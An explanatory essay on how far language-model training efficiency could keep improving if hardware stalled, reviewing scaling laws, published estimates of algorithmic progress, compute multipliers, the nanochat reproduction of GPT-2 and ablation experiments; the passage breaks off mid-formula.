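# How much cheaper language model training could become if hardware stopped improving

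## What training efficiency is and what a hardware stop would stop

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training one to a given standard costs far less than it did a few years ago. Chips became faster and cheaper, and separately researchers found methods, wrote code and gathered data that let a model reach the same standard with less computation. Training efficiency refers to this second kind of progress. People disagree about whether it would continue if chips stopped improving, partly because "efficiency" and "hardware progress" each cover several different things.

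### Compute and loss

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Later stages turn the network into an assistant or a problem-solver. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, points out that companies publish too little about the compute they use in these later stages, so most measurements of training efficiency concern pretraining.

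Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that one training run takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

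C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network multiplies by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation needed to compare a token with the earlier tokens in its passage. That computation is small for wide networks and short passages, but it grows with the length of the passage. The formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepMind's model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

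A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because most sentences could continue in more than one way. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning.

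Some of the published constants were substantially wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla these give a loss of about 1.97, of which the model-size and data penalties together make up 0.16. Halving that 0.16 with the old methods would take roughly fifty times the compute. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in compute, which is a good reason to measure progress in compute.

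The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. The corrected constants put the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's, while the published ones implied about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. Companies therefore often spend more on a training run than they would need to reach the same loss.

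*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions get worse as the gap widens between the small runs used for fitting and the large runs to be predicted.

### Efficiency gain, effective compute and headroom

An efficiency gain is the factor by which a change cuts the training compute needed for the same result. Research papers usually call it compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means that training reaches the same loss with half the compute.

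Gopher, Chinchilla's predecessor, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter, using roughly 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND estimate. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher. It predicts the same loss for a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 920 billion tokens, which needs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing the compute budget better between parameters and tokens therefore gives a gain of about 2, with no new chip or type of network. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that this correction alone gave a gain of between 2 and 4 for the largest models of the time.

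A developer can use such a gain to train a cheaper model or a better one. Hoffmann and colleagues used it to train a better model, Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain more carefully, as a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C). A single number such as "2" is the value of f at one C. The definition allows f to differ between small and large runs, and for some methods it may grow with scale.

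Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a gain of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is how much the old method would have needed to perform as well. Ho and colleagues break effective compute down into effective parameters and effective data. Because compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, improvements that doubled both effective parameters and effective data would raise effective compute fourfold.

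Headroom is the efficiency gain we could still get on existing hardware from better methods, code or data. The scaling law can't be used to determine how large it is, because the formula sets a minimum loss, E, but no minimum for the compute that a better method might need to reach a loss above E.

### Where savings come from

| Source of the saving | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations | The FLOP needed to reach a given loss | A better optimiser (the rule that turns error signals into changes of the parameters), or a better division between model size and text |
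| Faster or cheaper operations | The time, energy or money that each operation takes on the same chip | Code that keeps the chip busy, or arithmetic with fewer digits |
| Fewer tokens | The amount of distinct text needed | A method that learns more from repeated reading of the same documents |
| Better tokens | The content of the text | Filtering out junk, or adding text that another model wrote |

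Speeding up operations without reducing their number fits awkwardly into the definition of efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which organises one part of the calculation so that the chip wastes less time moving data. It saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it doesn't count as a gain when measured in FLOP. But it is as good as extra compute for someone with a fixed set of chips. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* expresses the compute of a run as the product of training time, number of processor cores, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a chip actually achieves. Raising utilisation from 30% to 45% would yield 50% more operations from the same machines in the same time. The room for improvement on existing hardware has to include these savings.

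Using less text and using less compute are also different aims, and they can conflict. A method that trains on a small dataset many times may need less text but more compute. If hardware stopped improving, that would be worthwhile only for a developer who is short of text.

It is hard to tell from loss alone which of two datasets is better, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Researchers often use scores on tests of knowledge or reasoning instead. The savings from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, depend on which compute is counted. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation can reproduce much of what a larger model has already achieved with less compute,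 but on its own it gives the developer of the largest model no obvious way to go further on the same budget.

### Three forms of hardware stop

If chips stop improving, the most likely cause is a physical limit. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models what happens if transistors cannot shrink beyond roughly the size of a single silicon atom, and projects that the speed of current types of graphics processor will level off between 2027 and 2035. Energy efficiency has more room to improve. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that chips made with the standard technology could eventually do about 200 times more operations per unit of energy than those of 2023, though some of the quantities behind that figure are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Progress could stall on either speed or energy efficiency while continuing on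 the other.

A shortage of electric power, memory chips, factory capacity or money could stop the total stock of chips from growing. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt of power, and spending on AI chips and data centres is nearing $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Flat spending would not stop the growth right away, because a company that buys the same number of chips every year adds to its total until its purchases only replace the machines it retires. Individual companies could also keep growing after the world's stock stopped. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could in principle have made a one-time gain of seven- to tenfold by taking over everyone else's.

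Finally, the compute of a single training run could hit a cap. Policy is the obvious cause, though in late 2026 there were only proposals. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown. At the end of November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, published an outline for legislation with mandatory risk assessments before training and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also quotes him saying that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. None of this is a cap on FLOP, but such rules could take that form.

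A cap on the size of single training runs would leave companies free to spend the rest of their compute on experiments, but other rules would limit experiments too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes to slow AI by limiting how much compute companies devote to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20% at one company. The company would keep all its chips, but its researchers would have less than a third as much compute for finding better training methods.

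Economics also limits how long runs can last. Epoch AI finds that the duration of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continued, runs would reach that length around 2027. A developer could respond by using more chips at once. Epoch AI notes in an analysis of construction delays that even after a company's total stock of chips starts growing more slowly, its largest run can keep growing for a time if the company gives that run a larger share of its chips.

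### What would be left

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the two factors multiply to 5.2, close to the observed total. On these figures, most of the growth comes from higher spending. If chips never improved again and spending kept rising at the same pace, training compute would still grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year, or about 2.5 if runs also stopped getting longer. A halt in chip improvement would therefore slow growth much less than a cap on the size of runs, which would stop it entirely.

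If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, and better methods, code and data make training 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 each year. The efficiency figure is near the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, though published estimates vary enormously. If training compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of only 3 each year. After two years, it would have grown by a factor of 9 instead of 225. That would still let a developer match today's result with a ninth of today's compute.

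This arithmetic assumes that the efficiency factor of 3 doesn't depend on the compute factor of 5, but it may. Suppose that only a factor of 1.5 comes from new discoveries, and the other factor of 2 comes from existing methods whose efficiency gains increase as training runs get larger each year. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would then improve by only 1.5 times a year, and even that could shrink if researchers need ever larger experiments to find the next improvement. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow progress in algorithms too. The main dispute is whether efficiency can keep improving without growth in compute.

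## The case that large savings remain

Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard, by a factor of several each year according to most published estimates. The savings came from network design, optimisers, data and code, so they did not depend on any single idea. Nobody has found the minimum compute required. The argument is that savings would continue for years after hardware stopped improving, because they come from ideas and engineering rather than new chips.

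Progress in other branches of computing gives some support to the view that large savings remain. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues reviews a test of SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false settings that satisfy a logical formula. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better programs improved performance roughly as much as two decades of better machines. In mixed-integer linear programming, which is common in scheduling and logistics, better algorithms made solvers about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, while better hardware added a factor of about 20. But a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had stagnated while others improved enormously, so the case that large savings remain for language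 models has to rest on evidence from language models themselves.

### A halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found enough information to use about 231 of them. For each, they recorded the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the model's perplexity (another way of expressing loss) on one of three standard text collections. Most results came from about 200 published papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves.

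They then took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more valuable with time:

N_eff = N · exp(g_N · (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(g_D · (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The growth rates g_N and g_D describe how quickly better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. With these effective quantities in place of N and D, the formula predicts a lower loss for a newer model than for an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Fitting the formula to results from real models gives estimates of the two rates. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the required compute would halve every 8 months.

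The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, and the ten best versions together give 7.8. With a halving time of 8 months, efficiency increases about 2.8-fold a year.

The paper's two versions give different intervals around this figure. The first gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference keeps the central estimate of 8 months but gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year. Epoch AI lists the same wide range as a 95% interval and attributes it to updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, still gives a range close to the first version's, 2 to 6 times a year, based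 on a 2024 study. If hardware stopped improving, the central estimate implies that training would become about 180 times cheaper over five years, while the low end of the wide interval implies a factor of about 7.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a slowdown by splitting the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and comparing the rates of progress before and after. Progress was faster after every split, though usually only slightly, so there was no sign up to 2023 that researchers were running out of ideas. The test has little statistical power, however, and could easily miss a modest change. The transformer, the network design that nearly all language models have used since about 2018, accounted for about a sevenfold gain in this analysis. That is roughly a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, or almost two years of progress, so most of the total came from other improvements.

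The estimated rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014. Ho and colleagues caution that they never observed a gain that large between two models in their data, and that some improvements may work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growing compute may explain much of that gain.

### Estimates from newer models

These data end in 2023 and measure only how well models predict text. More recent studies use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but a single benchmark can rarely be used to measure progress for long, because models soon score close to the maximum.

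Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Each model gets a capability score and each benchmark gets a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected result rises or falls along an S-shaped curve as the two numbers move apart. The researchers then relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

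C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Llama models, which are suitable because Meta trained the models within each family the same way at different sizes. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual gain of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or a factor of about 6.

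The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the original Llama family gives an annual gain of 5, while Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. If extra compute improves capability less, as the Llama 3.1 figures imply, then better methods must account for more of the progress. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50.

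The same fit gives the most direct estimate of progress if the compute of training runs stopped growing. The capability scores of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year in total. According to the formula, better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year at fixed training compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Leading models would then keep improving at a little over half their recent pace. This assumes that recipes would keep improving at the same rate, and that a better recipe gives the same gain at every scale. The researchers made the second assumption because they had too little data to test it.

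*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published it in December 2025. Scher instead measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after one company has first reached it. For each of several levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he took the models that successively set a new record for the least training compute and drew a line through them. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average that gives more weight to the levels he considers most informative is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

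The individual slopes range from about 2 to about 30,000. Scher illustrates how such extremes arise with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an exceptional amount of compute. It was the first model in his data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The difference arose because xAI had used much more compute than necessary, not because methods had improved by a factor of ten in a week.

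In a discussion below the post, Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the 2025 benchmark study, objected that such models drove the results. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and still found a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still considers the estimates too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and newer models often use more compute to work out each answer. Even so, the two agreed that 3 is too low for this kind of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out in September 2025, and both forecast how much less compute than it used a developer would need to match its score a year later. Scher's central forecast was a factor of 20 and Shah's was about 13.

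Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, often knows roughly how the first company got there, and can distil the earlier model. Fast catch-up shows that if hardware stopped improving, other developers could probably reproduce the best existing models at a small fraction of the original cost. It is weaker evidence of how far the best models could improve on the same budget.

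In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His own best guess was a factor of 10 a year, counting all stages of training. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of the rate as of September 2026.

| Estimate | Evidence | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023, with a time term in the scaling law | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 at first, later 1.5–64 |
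| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores, with k from three Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute used to reach each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted) | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on the literature | 10 | 2–50 |

A comparison at equal compute supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) scores substantially higher than GPT-3 (2020) on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although the two used about the same amount of training compute. The usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores implies that compute efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year. If OpenAI distilled the newer model from larger ones, the true gain was smaller.

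### How far off these estimates could be

All these estimates come from models that developers trained for their own purposes, not from experiments that assigned old and new methods to runs of the same size. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could distort the 2024 estimate.

The formula of Ho and colleagues treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, but some have better methods and data than others. Developers also choose how much text and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the most skilled developers also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the extra text, and so underestimates progress in methods. But developers with better methods may instead use less text, because they can beat their rivals without using more. In that case,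 the fit underestimates the value of text and overestimates progress in methods.

Whitfill gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. For data, the estimated rate of progress is a fraction:

rate = β_year / β

The numerator measures how fast the loss falls with time, and β measures how fast it falls with more text. Experiments that hold methods fixed, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues, put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Using the experimental value would make the estimated rate about nine times smaller. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would grow from eight months to six years, the annual gain would shrink from a factor of 2.8 to about 1.12, and the remaining savings would look much smaller.

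Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and publication dates but an assumed true rate of progress of 45% a year. When better methods had a correlation of 0.5 with more text, the procedure estimated a rate of only 16.5%, and with the opposite correlation it estimated 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much skill varies between developers, which nobody knows. Anson Ho has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

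The 2025 benchmark study avoids part of the problem by estimating k only from models that share a recipe, but that leaves just twelve models. Scher's method doesn't require an estimate of k, but its results are sensitive to which developers happened to reach each level first and how wasteful they were.

Another weakness is the lack of data on post-training, the stages after pretraining. The 2024 study leaves these stages out, so it misses any savings in them. The benchmark studies include the performance gains from post-training but mostly omit the compute it used, so they understate how much compute newer models needed. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models in his data, though he names Grok 4 as an exception that used a lot. The omission matters more as companies use more compute for these stages. Training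 models to reason at length before answering is a major advance, and Epoch AI lists an estimate that the early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 on difficult science and mathematics tests. No one outside the companies knows how much compute that training took.

Anson Ho still thinks a severalfold gain each year is plausible, because different methods and case studies support it. That is reasonable, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because several estimates share authors, compute figures and assumptions, and so could share errors. The evidence strongly suggests that developers have found substantial savings, but it doesn't support a confident forecast based on any one annual rate.

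### Compute multipliers inside companies

AI companies can measure savings directly by training models with and without a change. They publish few of these measurements, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described the general pattern in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from early 2025. He writes that every leading company regularly finds small efficiency gains, which he calls compute multipliers, of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while very large ones of about 10x. A 2020 paper from his team put the combined gain at 1.68x a year, and he guessed that it had since risen to about 4x a year.

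Cutting training costs fourfold in a year would take two medium improvements, or about eight small ones, provided their effects multiply. Large savings could therefore come from a steady supply of modest improvements that work together, without another invention on the scale of the transformer. Amodei also explains that such savings don't reduce spending, because companies use them to train better models for the same money or more.

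Amodei's main example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for about $6 million by its own account. He estimates that it nearly matched the performance of US models seven to ten months older, at a good deal lower cost. He attributes this mostly to engineering, including better handling of the key-value cache (stored results from earlier tokens) and a more extreme form of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. He considers the saving in line with the trend. However, the essay argues for limits on chip exports to China, and a cheap Chinese model weakens that argument less if its savings were to be expected.

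Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain per year. That rate would multiply to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Even allowing for slower progress in the early years, Byrnes takes Amodei's account to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold. He estimates that improvements to the learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, give a combined gain of about 10-fold at most. He first put this at 3 to 5, but raised it after readers pointed out things he had missed. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and is disagreeing with someone who has far more experience and access to private data.

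He suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. Connecting them all is harder, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers' work is valuable, but recording it as a 1.5-fold gain counts it twice if the new chips were already counted as delivering the usual share of their peak speed. The same thing can happen when a new chip supports faster arithmetic with fewer digits and staff adapt the training code to use it.

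Amodei's figure of 4 may include hardware gains as well as better methods, because he writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Dividing it by the recent growth in chip performance per dollar, about 1.49 times a year, would leave about 2.7, close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Double counting matters more for a hardware stop than for most other purposes. If a company never bought new types of chip or built larger clusters, its engineers would have no new losses of utilisation to fix. They could still improve the code for the machines they had, but Byrnes points out that such work is limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number needs at least one bit.

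Byrnes connects this to a broader disagreement. Some people think researchers soon get close to the best possible efficiency for the data and hardware they have. Others think a great many improvements remain, which would take thousands of person-years to find and would together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. The case that large savings remain depends on the second view. Byrnes leans towards the first, though he considers the history of language models only modest evidence for it.

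### Training GPT-2 for 73 dollars

One of the clearest records of falling training costs is for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. According to figures from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat, a public project for training small chat models, scored higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The training run took 3.04 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73.

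The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of 2.5 a year. Many of the recent improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Anyone can download nanochat and repeat the run, so at least the new cost isn't in doubt.

The factor of 600 includes gains from cheaper and faster chips, which would end if hardware stopped improving. Byrnes suggests the split below. The last column shows each factor spread evenly over the seven years.

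| Source of the saving | Byrnes's factor | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation from hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 1.26 |
| Faster code | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| Total | 600 | 2.49 |

Byrnes guessed at this split. He chose plausible factors that multiply to 600 and says he didn't check them in detail. If they are right, training became 100 times cheaper without any change in hardware, or about 1.9 times cheaper each year. Almost half of that saving, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on educational text that its makers selected much more carefully. CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, so educational text probably improves CORE scores more than it would improve general text prediction.

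The hardware factor of 6 is probably too low. Byrnes bases it on a general trend of computation per dollar rising 30% a year, not on the two machines involved. OpenAI paid $8 per chip-hour and Karpathy about $3, which accounts for a factor of 2.7. A total of 6 would therefore mean that an H100 does only 2.25 times as much useful work per hour as a TPU v3. The H100 is about four years newer and very likely does more. If hardware contributed a factor of 20, everything else would contribute a factor of 30, or about 1.6 a year. That would still be a large saving, but at the low end of the published estimates.

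GPT-2 is also an easy benchmark to match, because it was an early model of its kind and researchers have had seven years to learn how. The comparison shows that there was a lot of room to cut training costs at GPT-2's scale in 2019, but not how much remains at the scale of today's largest models, which already include most of the improvements that nanochat uses.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. This is an outside estimate, not a figure from OpenAI. If it is right, OpenAI produced a clearly better model without a larger training run, which is partial evidence that savings remain at the frontier.

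In the 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, a score of 2.65. The difference of 0.56 is about what the leading models normally gain in a year. With the study's average k of 0.168, closing that gap only by enlarging the training run would take about 28 times as much compute. The lowest k from the Llama families raises that factor to about 106, and the highest lowers it to about 16.

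Larger training runs can reveal the full benefit of an existing method, but they can't explain an improvement between two models when the newer one used less compute. Such improvements are evidence against the view that efficiency improves only because training runs grow. Anson Ho makes a similar point about the year before his February 2026 review, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more convincing explanation for this than methods whose gains increase with scale.

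But total training compute doesn't show how compute shifted between stages. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that teaches models to reason by rewarding correct answers, was still so small that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. OpenAI could therefore shrink the whole run while greatly increasing the compute for its most productive part. A developer under a cap on training runs could do the same, but only until the new stage took up most of the budget. After that, it would need a better method or another stage that had received little compute. GPT-5 also uses more compute than GPT-4.5 to answer difficult questions, so users pay for part of the improvement each time they run it.

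OpenAI also faced much looser limits than a complete halt would impose. It had already trained GPT-4.5 and could use that model's output to teach later ones. Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, partly learned from GPT-4.5 in this way. The company could also use a growing stock of chips for experiments. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a cap on single training runs wouldn't immediately stop progress, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the total stock of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI didn't expect the pattern to last, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

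## The case that past savings depended on growing compute

Training can seem to become more efficient every year even if nobody invents anything. If a method's advantage over its predecessor is larger in big training runs than in small ones, the measured advantage will rise as developers build bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this effect accounts for most of the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute the growth that Ho and colleagues measured mainly to two changes, and argue that efficiency would have improved very little for training runs that stayed small.

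### How a gain grows without a new invention

The effect follows from the way loss falls with compute. Reducible loss is the part of the loss above the minimum, E. Suppose that it falls in proportion to C^−0.04 under an old method and C^−0.05 under a new one, and that the two methods perform equally well at some compute C₀. To match the old method's result with compute C, the new method needs compute C′, where

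(C′/C₀)^−0.05 = (C/C₀)^−0.04, so C′ = C₀ · (C/C₀)^0.8

The efficiency gain is C/C′, which equals (C/C₀)^0.2.

| Compute under the old method | Compute under the new method for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | C₀ | 1 |
| 10⁵ × C₀ | 10⁴ × C₀ | 10 |
| 10¹⁰ × C₀ | 10⁸ × C₀ | 100 |

A company that adopted the new method and then enlarged its training runs from 10⁴ to 10⁸ times C₀ would see its gain over the old method rise from 10x to 100x without any further invention. If its training compute grew by a factor of 5 a year, this would take a little under six years, and an outside observer could record it as algorithmic progress of about 1.5x a year. If the company's compute stopped growing at 10⁴ times C₀, the gain would stay at 10x.

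The main estimate in the 2025 benchmark study assumes that better training recipes help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues note that an innovation could instead raise k, the benefit of extra compute, making its advantage grow with the size of the training run. Testing this would require leading models trained at very different scales.

### Taking a modern Transformer apart

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They tried several learning rates for each version, then measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached.

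| Older component | Modern component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each block of the network | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD, a basic optimiser | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position signals | Rotary position signals | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

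Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, position signals mark the order of the tokens, and the activation function is the nonlinear step between multiplications. None of the changes to these components made training even twice as efficient.

The researchers then reverted the normalisation, position signals, activation function and learning-rate schedule together to rebuild something close to the original 2017 Transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the usual type of network for language before the Transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. For this comparison, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9. The step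 from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both figures, so the discrepancy comes from the later changes.

They attribute this to components being suited to the systems they belong to. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T. Someone who judged modern engines by that experiment would overestimate how much better they are.

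The size of the discrepancy depends on how the gains are estimated. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to runs of many sizes. Individual training curves instead give a gain of 2.7 over the 2017-style Transformer, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 over the LSTM. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about any total found by multiplying separate measurements, such as Amodei's small compute multipliers. Their combined effect would be smaller than the product if their gains partly overlap.

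The measured 7.9-fold gain leaves out some important changes, so the paper multiplies it by estimates from other studies: about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This gives a total gain of about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same period is 22,000-fold, almost 300 times as large.

### LSTMs against Transformers

To see whether larger runs could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The Transformers had from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All were trained on the same collection of web text, with 40 training tokens per parameter. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network at 11 sizes, so that neither used settings chosen for the other. The final experiments took three days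 on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

They fitted each family's best results with

L − 1.9 = A · C^−α

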